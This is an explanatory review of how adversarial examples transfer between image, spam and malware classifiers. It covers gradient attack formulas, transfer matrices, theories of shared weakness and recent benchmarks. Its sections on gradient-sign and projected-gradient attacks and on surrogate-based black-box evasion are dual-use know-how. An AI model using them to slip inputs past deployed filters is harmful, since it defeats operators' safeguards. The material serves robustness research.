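# How adversarial examples transfer between similar classifiers, and how comparing model scores can reveal shared weaknesses

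## Adversarial examples, model scores and what it means to transfer

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They added barely visible patterns to photographs that the image network AlexNet had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every picture in their published sample an ostrich.

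Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one model often fools others, including models whose workings the attacker has never seen. This is a security problem because an attacker can prepare the attack in private on their own model. Transfer is also useful to defenders, because two models that fail on the same altered input share a weakness. Comparing the models' scores on the same inputs is one way to find such weaknesses early.

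### From input to score to decision

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam for emails or a thousand kinds of object for photographs. Most classifiers first compute a score, such as the probability that a message is harmful, and then turn it into a decision, usually by comparing it with a threshold. A classifier with many categories computes one score for each and picks the highest. Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013). In that study, the score is a continuous function g(x) of the file's features x, and the detector labels the file "legitimate" when g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise.

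The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold. A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 will block messages that score 0.52 and 0.95, but the first has a margin of 0.02 and the second a margin of 0.45, so an attacker has much less work to do on the first. The margin also matters once an input has got past the filter. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that an operator can easily stop an input that barely gets past by shifting the threshold a little, so their attack pushed the score as far as possible.

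Any classifier fails if an attacker may change the input without limit, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make. For images, the budget usually limits how much each pixel can change. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most four. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggested limiting the number of words the attacker can change, because a message that has lost its meaning is useless to the spammer.

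### Two ways to find a harmful change

Random noise harms a classifier's accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. They do more damage because of their direction, which an attacker with full access to the model can compute. Attacks made with such access are called white-box attacks. Few real attackers have that much access, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the main reason to study these attacks is that they test a system against the worst case.

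Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives a low score to the correct label y of input x. An attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives how fast the loss would rise for a slight increase in each pixel's value.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which uses this list once:

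x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The method keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. It adds the budget, ε, to each pixel where an increase would raise the loss and subtracts ε where a decrease would. If the score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, the whole change moves it by ε × m × n, so for a fixed ε the effect grows with the number of pixels. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 of the pixel range, this one step gave a simple one-layer classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That budget is large, but it is defensible for digits because nearly every pixel is plain ink or plain paper. For a photograph, the same researchers used 0.007.

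One big step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way, and in a deep network it does not. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π brings the input back within the budget whenever a step overshoots it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with a budget of 16/255. The single-step method succeeded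 on 49.2% of images and a ten-step version on 99.6%.

Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer, such as "ostrich". The attacker replaces y with the chosen label and reverses the sign, so that each step lowers the loss for that label. For a yes-or-no filter, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

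### Transfer and its measurement

An attacker with no access to a system can make adversarial examples on a different model, called the surrogate, and then try them on the system, called the target model. The term "target model" is unrelated to targeted attacks, and most transfer experiments use untargeted ones. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. A transfer matrix lists these rates for a group of models, with surrogates as rows and targets as columns.

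Szegedy and colleagues published the first such results for deep networks. To test whether the exact pattern that fools a network is an accident of that network's training, they split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half and network C from the second. A and C had the same layer sizes, which differed from B's. For each network, the researchers found very small changes to the test images that made it misclassify every image, then tested the other two on the altered images. They repeated the test with the same changes enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each cell below gives the error rate in per cent with the small change, then with the enlarged one.

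| Surrogate | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100 / 100 | 26.2 / 98 | 5.9 / 43 |
| B (first half, other layer sizes) | 6.25 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 5.1 / 22 |
| C (second half) | 8.2 / 27 | 8.2 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| Random noise of equal size | 2.2 / 2.6 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 2.7 |

With the small changes, transfer between the two halves of the data was slight but real, with 5.9% of A's examples fooling C, compared with 2.4% for noise. Enlarging the change raised the rate to 43%, while the rate for noise of the same size stayed below 3%. A minimal example is just past the point where the surrogate's decision flips, and that point is different on another model. For this reason, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made examples that the surrogate gets wrong as confidently as the budget allows. The results for the larger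 changes also suggest that, for these networks, sharing data mattered more than sharing layer sizes. A and B fooled each other at least 96% of the time, while A's examples fooled C 43% of the time and C's fooled A 27% of the time. As these last two rates show, transfer between two models can also depend on which one the examples were made on.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) later used the same layout to compare families of methods, from decision trees to neural networks. Matrices of this kind are easy to misread without each classifier's error rate on unaltered images. In another of Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, a heavily constrained linear classifier got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong and 21.1% of the adversarial examples made on a small neural network, so the examples did not raise its error rate.

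The choice of which examples to count can also mislead. Wang and colleagues calculate transfer rates over all the altered images, including those that failed to fool the surrogate. Measured this way, the single-step attack on the surrogate ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, an older image network, 54.6% of the time, which is more often than it fooled ResNet-50. About half of the altered images had not fooled ResNet-50, so the rate among those that did could be quite different. The ten-step attack does not have this problem, because nearly all its examples fooled ResNet-50. It transferred to VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time, less often than the single-step attack, although it was stronger against ResNet-50.

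Counting the wrong points can also make an attack seem to transfer less often than it does. *Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML software library, gives an average transfer rate of 66.13% on a toy problem with three categories. The attack pushes every point towards one category, but the rate includes the points that already belonged there, roughly a third, which could hardly become errors. Among the remaining points, the attack transferred almost every time.

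In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues also observed that models that misclassify the same adversarial example often give the same wrong answer. They generated examples using the maxout network and tested them on the one-layer classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if choosing at random among the nine wrong digits. A third model of a very different design, which gave high confidence only to inputs near its stored patterns, still matched the maxout network's wrong digit in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this agreement to different networks learning much the same linear function of the data, which is one of several explanations of transfer.

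Getting a second model to give a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose is harder. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred readily between large image models, but that examples made with the targeted methods then in use rarely got a second model to give the chosen label. Making the examples on several surrogates at once worked much better. Targeted transfer is still difficult. One targeted method in Wang and colleagues' benchmark produced the chosen label every time on ResNet-50 but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16, although the best method in the same comparison reached 80.5%.

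### What "similar" can mean

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a range for reported transfer rates of "a few percent to almost 100%", depending on the surrogate, the target and the dataset. Some of that variation reflects how similar the two models are, and models can be similar in several ways.

Models can differ in architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers and connections. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are both convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, and the ten-step examples from ResNet-50 fooled one only 7.5% of the time. Models can also be trained on different examples of the same kind, as networks A and C were. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks transfer between networks with the same architecture and different data as the easiest kind, followed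 by transfer between architectures and then transfer between tasks. Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged examples do not fit that order neatly, because changing the data reduced transfer more than changing the layer sizes did. But a change in layer sizes is much smaller than the difference between a convolutional network and a transformer.

How well adversarial examples transfer also depends on how the models were trained. Adversarial training hardens a model against adversarial examples by training it on them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that image models hardened this way resisted examples made on ordinary models but were vulnerable to examples made on other hardened models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found the same pattern within several families of defence, including models that take both images and text and use hardened image components.

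Models can also derive from the same earlier model. Two teams may adapt the same pre-trained model to different uses, or one team may use distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. NIST notes that organisations increasingly rely on pre-trained models, so products from unconnected companies may be built on the same one.

Finally, models can have similar internal representations, the patterns of activity in the layers between input and output. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn against inferring this from the models' outputs. Two models can give similar outputs from dissimilar representations, and even representations that look similar don't guarantee similar outputs.

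### Comparing scores with and without the answers

Models' outputs are easier to compare than their representations, because anyone who can submit inputs and read the results can compare outputs without looking inside either model. How much the comparison reveals depends on whether the correct labels are known.

Suppose two filters judge the same 1,000 messages and each gets 100 wrong. Checking their answers against the correct labels shows that they both got 60 of the same messages wrong. The joint failure rate is then 6%, far above the 1% expected if their errors were independent. An analyst can read those 60 messages and sort them by type.

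Without labels, a comparison shows only where the filters disagree. They disagree on 80 messages, the 40 that only the first got wrong and the 40 that only the second did. One filter must be wrong on each of these, so they are worth having a person check. The comparison can't identify the 60 shared mistakes, which are among the 920 messages on which the filters agree. This is the basic limit of comparing models without labels. With more than two categories, a few shared mistakes do show up as disagreements, because two models can choose different wrong categories. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, the maxout network and the one-layer classifier did so in 15.4% of their joint errors.

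A model's score carries more information than its decision. If two filters block any message that scores above 0.5, and one gives a message 0.51 while the other gives it 0.98, comparing their decisions shows no difference, even though the first filter came close to letting the message through. Comparing scores makes sense only if a given score means the same thing for both filters, which is often not true of raw scores from separately trained models. The usual remedy is calibration, which adjusts each filter's scores so that, for example, about 70% of the messages it scores at 0.7 are harmful.

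## Theory: why similar classifiers share weaknesses

Demontis and colleagues used the gradients of the surrogate and the target to estimate how much damage a transferred attack does. Their formula helps predict which pairs of models will share adversarial examples, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. Other researchers have looked for an explanation in the training data.

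### Gradient size and alignment

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If an attacker makes a small change δ to the input, the target's loss rises by roughly δ · g, the change in each pixel multiplied by the matching entry of g and added up over all the pixels:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · g

The attacker doesn't know g and has to use ĝ instead. The algebra is simplest when the budget ε limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) and not the change to each pixel. The strongest attack on the surrogate then moves the input the full distance ε in the direction of ĝ:

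δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Here ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Putting this δ into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

ΔL ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

The damage depends on the budget ε, the size of the target's gradient g and the angle θ between the two gradients, but not on the size of the surrogate's gradient, which cancels out. cos θ is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer. A white-box attack on the target uses g itself, so its cosine is 1 and its damage is ε · ‖g‖. For an attack built on the surrogate, cos θ is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that carries over to the target.

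For linear models, the formula is exact. Suppose a spam filter scores each message by a weighted sum of two features and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A spammer builds a surrogate with weights (4, 3), a vector of length 5, and moves a message's features a distance of 0.5 in the direction opposite the weights. This change of (−0.4, −0.3) lowers the surrogate's score by 2.5. The table shows the effect of the same change on three targets, each of which scores the original message 2 above its threshold.

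| Target's weights | Cosine with surrogate | Fall in score, transferred attack | Fall in score, white-box attack | Does the transferred attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.96 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| (4, −3) | 0.28 | 0.7 | 2.5 | No |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.25 | No |

The target with weights (4, −3) withstands the transferred attack because lowering the second feature raises its score, which cancels more than half of the drop from lowering the first. Against an attacker with full access, it is no more secure than the (3, 4) target. The transferred attack would also succeed if the spammer could move the message by about 1.43, compared with 0.4 for a white-box attack.

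The (1.5, 2) target has the same direction as (3, 4) but half the length, and it resists both attacks. But gradient size matters only relative to the margin. Halving all of a filter's weights and its threshold also halves its margins and leaves every decision the same.

The formula is only approximate for deep networks, because their gradients change with the input. Later work proved bounds instead. *TRS* (2021) gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises as the two models' gradients become more similar and falls as the models become less smooth, meaning that their gradients change faster from one input to the next. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a similar bound from gradient similarity and the smoothness of the surrogate.

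### How well the gradients predict transfer

Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. If retraining the surrogate on a new sample of data would greatly change its loss at an input, an attack on that input may exploit a quirk of the original sample, which the target is unlikely to share. They measured this variability as the variance of the loss across ten training sets from the same source.

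They tested the three factors on five kinds of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks. They trained one version of each kind with strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) and one with weak. One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for surrogates and targets. The other was to detect malicious Android apps, where the attack could add features but not remove any.

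Alignment predicted transfer well on the digits. The researchers divided each target's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under a white-box attack, and this ratio correlated at 0.91 with the cosine between the gradients. On the Android apps the correlation was 0.69. For poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of altering inputs, it was only 0.31. Some transferred poisoning attacks did more damage than white-box ones, which the first-order formula rules out. According to the researchers, the search for an attack can get stuck on the target's irregular loss, while a smoother surrogate leads it to a better solution.

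Gradient size predicted vulnerability to white-box attack only among classifiers of the same kind. In each kind, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. But the weakly regularised logistic classifier was not the most vulnerable on the digits, even though it had the largest gradients of any classifier.

The same restriction applies to variability, but within each kind of classifier, the less variable surrogate worked better for altering inputs. When the overall length of the alteration was limited to 2, examples from a strongly regularised linear support vector machine gave the targets an average error rate of 69%, compared with 22% for examples from a weakly regularised one. For neural networks the difference was smaller, 66% against 56%. *Defense That Attacks* found across 36 image models that adversarially trained models make better surrogates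 than ordinary ones, which may be partly because they are smoother.

Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no gradient, so the formula cannot describe their weakness. With a budget of only 1, examples from almost every surrogate made them misclassify about half of the digits. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found one that told 8 from 9 by checking whether a single pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. But on the Android apps, where each attack changed only a few features, random forests were among the most resistant targets.

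### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The gradient is the most damaging direction in which to perturb an input, but an attacker allowed a larger perturbation than necessary can also succeed in other directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts how many of these directions two models share. If causing an error takes only a fraction α of the extra loss that the best attack could produce, and the loss is close to linear, then up to 1/α² orthogonal directions will each be enough. An attacker allowed five times the necessary perturbation therefore has up to 25. The more directions each model is vulnerable in, the more likely the two models' vulnerable regions are to overlap.

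For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions on the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions on the surrogate, of which only about two transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions therefore applies to one pair of simple networks, with large allowed perturbations (an overall length of 5).

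This overlap suggests that the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where their answers change, lie close together. To check, the researchers moved from each test image along straight lines towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class and a random point, and recorded where each model's answer changed. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. In the adversarial direction, the average distance to a neural network's boundary was 1.64 and the average gap to a second network's boundary was 0.32, so a change of about 2 would, on average, cross both. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' results with enlarged changes.

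Saying that two classifiers have nearby decision boundaries almost restates the fact that adversarial examples transfer between them, so the researchers also looked for a property of the data that would cause transfer. They took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted every test image along the line from its own class's average towards the other's. This attack doesn't require a surrogate model. In their experiments, every accurate linear model had weights that pointed partly along that line, so the shift lowered its score for the right answer. They proved that the shift also makes a more complex classifier misclassify some inputs if its internal features largely preserve the direction of the shift and its final layer is sufficiently aligned with the difference between the class averages in those features.

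With a shift of length 4, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. All three met the condition on their internal features. A convolutional network did not, and its accuracy fell less, to 76%. The conditions are therefore sufficient for some transfer but not necessary.

Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples without those examples transferring between them. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel alone carries any information about the digit, so a linear model cannot use them, but a quadratic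 model can multiply the two and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

On the new images, both models were still easy to fool, but neither attack transferred. Ordinary adversarial patterns fooled only the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker who knew about both weaknesses could still fool both models by combining the two changes. The dataset is artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset behaves like it.

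### Fragile patterns in common data

The two central pixels are an extreme example of a pattern that predicts the label well but can be reversed by a small change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ordinary datasets are full of such patterns. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Two classifiers trained on similar data therefore tend to learn the same fragile patterns, and a change that reverses those patterns will fool both.

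Ilyas and colleagues defined features for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f(x) that gives each input a number, with an average of zero across inputs. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, because its sign then tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. An attacker can use features that are useful but not robustly useful to mislead the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues called these non-robust features.

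To test whether such features are real, the researchers trained classifiers on images that mostly looked mislabelled to people. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, say a dog, they chose another label, say "cat", and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat. They then stored the altered image with the label "cat". A new classifier trained only on these altered images labelled 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must have carried information that classifiers can use to recognise real cats.

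In that version, the researchers chose the new labels at random. A response by Gabriel Goh showed that a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the attack had changed slightly. In a stricter version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so that all dogs were labelled as cats, for example. A classifier that relied on the visible dog would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

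To test the link to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the stricter collection, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this collection. This result fits the idea that transfer depends on learning the same fragile features, although five architectures are a small sample.

Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran made examples that fool one network but not others of the same design, and found that a classifier could not learn the task from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table shows percentage accuracy on unaltered test images.

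| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3 | 94.1 |
| Adversarial, with random new labels | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| Adversarial, same wrong label for each class | 43.7 | 33.4 |
| Non-transferring, with random new labels | – | 11.3 |
| Non-transferring, same wrong label for each class | – | 7.8 |

The classifier learned almost nothing from the non-transferring examples. When Crawford and colleagues applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used to train the network, about 86% of the non-transferring examples went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of the ordinary ones.

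How common each kind is depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They measured how far each successful attack moved the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. At a budget of 1/255, about half of the successful attacks moved it by less than 5% of that difference. At 8/255, only 0.1% did. These results suggest that, besides overshooting the boundary, larger changes transfer better because they are enough to alter features that many networks use, while small ones often exploit only one network's quirks.

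Their measure classes an attack as model-specific because it hardly affects the copies, so by definition such attacks rarely transfer to them. The independent evidence for two kinds of adversarial example comes from the retraining and distortion tests. All the copies also had the same architecture, and the proportions of the two kinds could differ between, say, a convolutional network and a transformer.

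### Interference inside the network

Ilyas and colleagues attributed the shared weakness to the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposed a mechanism inside the network that could also produce a shared weakness. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. It can do so by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on natural inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can make many small changes whose side effects add up.

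The correlations in the training data constrain how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data may develop similar interference. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks where they could control how much the features overlapped. As the feature arrangements of different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. The attacks also closely matched the directions their theory predicted. This match is weaker evidence for the theory than it sounds, because their main test network was linear and the predicted direction was the gradient of the difference between two scores.

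*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. Superposition is harder to establish as a cause in ordinary networks. In the image network ResNet-18, the researchers could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because they could not control superposition directly.

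### The shape of the data

In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Chen and Liu (2023) wanted to explain why even an inaccurate surrogate can produce examples that transfer, as Papernot and colleagues had observed. Similar decision boundaries don't explain this well. They assumed that natural data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and natural images occupy only a thin region of the space. An adversarial change can move an image along the surface or off it.

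In their model, a two-class classifier multiplies two numbers:

f(x) = b(x) · φ(x), where φ(x) = (r − d) / (r + d)

The first number, b(x), is positive near the region the classifier has learned for one class and negative near the region for the other. The second, φ, depends on d, the distance from x to the shape the classifier has learned for the data as a whole. It is 1 on that shape, 0 at distance r and negative further out. If r = 1, an image with b = 0.9 has a score of 0.9 on the shape. At d = 1.5, φ is −0.2, so if b stays the same, the score becomes 0.9 × −0.2 = −0.18 and the decision flips.

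If the surrogate and the target have learned the same φ, an off-sheet change that flips one classifier's prediction will also flip the other's, even if the surrogate confuses the two classes. Chen and Liu proved this for every input inside the regions that the surrogate has learned. They also proved that if each classifier's φ instead follows a band around its own class regions, then for some inputs no adversarial example from the surrogate fools the target.

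The sheet's curvature also matters. Where the sheet bends tightly, moving an image away from one part can bring it close to another, so it never gets far enough from the sheet to flip the decision. Chen and Liu proved that every natural input has an off-sheet adversarial example if r is smaller than a constant Δ, the largest distance by which the sheet can be thickened on both sides without the thickened parts overlapping. They suggest that the lack of such examples at some inputs is one reason transferred attacks succeed less often than attacks that estimate the target's gradient by querying it.

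These results depend on strong assumptions. The target makes no errors on natural data, the classes are well separated, and φ turns negative by construction. In the main transfer theorem, both classifiers also have exactly the same φ, which comes close to assuming the shared weakness that the theorem is meant to explain. Chen and Liu proved a weaker result for ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, that approximate these classifiers. They showed that a transferred example reduces the target's confidence, but not that it changes the answer. In their one experiment, which did not test transfer, they trained a small network on two clusters of points in a plane and confirmed that its score fell with distance from the plane.

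### Classifiers that compute the same function

If two classifiers give the same score to every possible input, any altered input that fools one must also fool the other. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this guarantee does not extend to attacks on the models' internal representations. Write the first classifier as w · h(x), where h(x) is its internal representation and w the weights that turn it into a score. A second classifier can store the same information in rotated form, as Q⁻¹h(x), and use the weights Qᵀw. The two rotations cancel, so the classifiers give identical scores even though their representations differ.

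If the attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation, the first classifier's score moves by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are usually different. For the strongest attack on the first classifier and a random rotation, the ratio of the two effects is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This cosine has the same form as the one in Demontis and colleagues' formula, but here nothing makes the two directions line up. With 512 internal dimensions, the second classifier's score moves on average by about 3.5% as much as the first's, and half the time it moves in the opposite direction.

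Real classifiers trained separately do not compute the same function. They may agree on nearly all natural images and still differ on altered ones, so high accuracy in both does not guarantee transfer. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only their random starting points, and each reached about 95% accuracy. Changes to the input pixels transferred well between the networks. Equally successful changes to the internal layers mostly did not, though there was some transfer at the first layer. They also found that in language models, attacks on internal representations transferred only between models whose representations were already closely aligned.

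## Experiments with image classifiers

Most of the experimental evidence on transfer comes from image classifiers. Published transfer rates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from differences in how large a change researchers allow, which surrogate they use and which errors they count.

### Early transfer matrices

Papernot and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models that learn in different ways. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they compared neural networks with four simpler methods. Logistic regression scores each possible digit by a weighted sum of the pixels. A support vector machine places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single pixels, and nearest neighbours gives an image the label of the training images most like it.

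For each method, the researchers trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 images and tested each model on adversarial examples made using the others. Examples made using one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and the rate between neural networks was at least 49%. Examples transferred less often between models within each of the other three methods.

The researchers then trained one model per method on 50,000 images and tested every pairing of source and target model. Examples made on logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the neural network was the least vulnerable, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. When all five models voted, the result was still wrong for 44.14% of the examples made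 on logistic regression.

Most of these attacks could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, about four times the limit of 16/255 now common for photographs. The attack on the decision tree made changes only about a tenth as large as those of the other attacks, so its transfer rates are not comparable with theirs.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* tested transfer across different learning methods. In the same year, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* compared targeted and untargeted attacks, and found that targeted examples transferred far less well. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, argued that when a targeted example transfers, the two models probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way. Transfer of an untargeted example is weaker evidence of similarity, because two models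 can misclassify the same image for different reasons.

### How researchers test transfer now

For their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred attacks and compared them under the same conditions. They started from 1,000 photographs and made most of the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255. They tested the examples on three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. Some newer methods did no better than established ones, which suggests that earlier comparisons had not always been fair.

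Transfer rates in the benchmark also depended strongly on the attack. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised the ten-step attack's success from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on a vision transformer. A more elaborate method called GRA reached 84.6% and 46.3%, respectively. Because the models were the same throughout, a low rate from a simple attack does not prove that two models share few weaknesses.

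One target, an adversarially trained model, misclassified 39.7% of the images under the plain ten-step attack and only slightly more, 49.7%, under GRA. Many of these errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. The benchmark counts every wrong answer on an altered image as a success, and adversarially trained models often misclassify ordinary photographs. The eight used as targets in *Defense That Attacks* misclassified an average of 36% of unaltered images.

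### Separating shared weakness from damage

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that common tests can overstate how much weakness models share. A change of 16/255 may damage the image enough that many models misclassify it without being sensitive to the same pattern. Researchers may also attribute transfer to similar architectures when it comes from similar training.

They used four controls against these mistakes:

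- They cut the budget to 4/255, which leaves less room for visible damage.
- They ran targeted attacks, because damage alone is unlikely to push a model towards one particular wrong label.
- They paired models that had the same architecture but different training.
- They selected 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack, so that existing errors would not count as successes.

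The table shows average transfer rates, in per cent, from a standard ResNet-50 to three other standard models: the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. OPS was the most successful of the six specialised transfer methods tested.

| Test | Plain gradient descent | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
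| Targeted, 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

At 4/255, OPS still fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 96.4% of the images, so the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% is almost entirely due to weaker transfer.

The fall does not prove that most of the successes at 16/255 came from damage. Plain gradient descent had the same budget, and the three targets still classified about 94% of its images correctly, so a change of that size does not have to ruin an image. A larger change can also cross two decision boundaries that are close together but not identical, which is a shared weakness rather than damage. The targeted result at 16/255 also suggests a shared weakness, since damage alone can hardly explain why a second model gave 11.7% of the images the attacker's chosen label.

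The choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the choice of attack. Examples made with plain gradient descent at 16/255 fooled standard models 78.5% of the time when the surrogate was an adversarially trained Swin-B, compared with 6.2% when it was the standard ResNet-50.

### Transfer between adversarially trained models

The same researchers built a transfer matrix for adversarially trained versions of the four architectures, using plain gradient descent and a budget of 4/255. The first number in each cell is the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded. The second, the normalised rate, is that percentage divided by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target.

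| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 (white-box) | 1.4 / 0.10 | 8.4 / 0.20 | 3.6 / 0.11 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 / 0.21 | 14.2 (white-box) | 7.4 / 0.18 | 5.0 / 0.15 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 / 0.23 | 1.6 / 0.11 | 42.0 (white-box) | 5.4 / 0.17 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 / 0.22 | 2.2 / 0.15 | 13.6 / 0.32 | 32.4 (white-box) |

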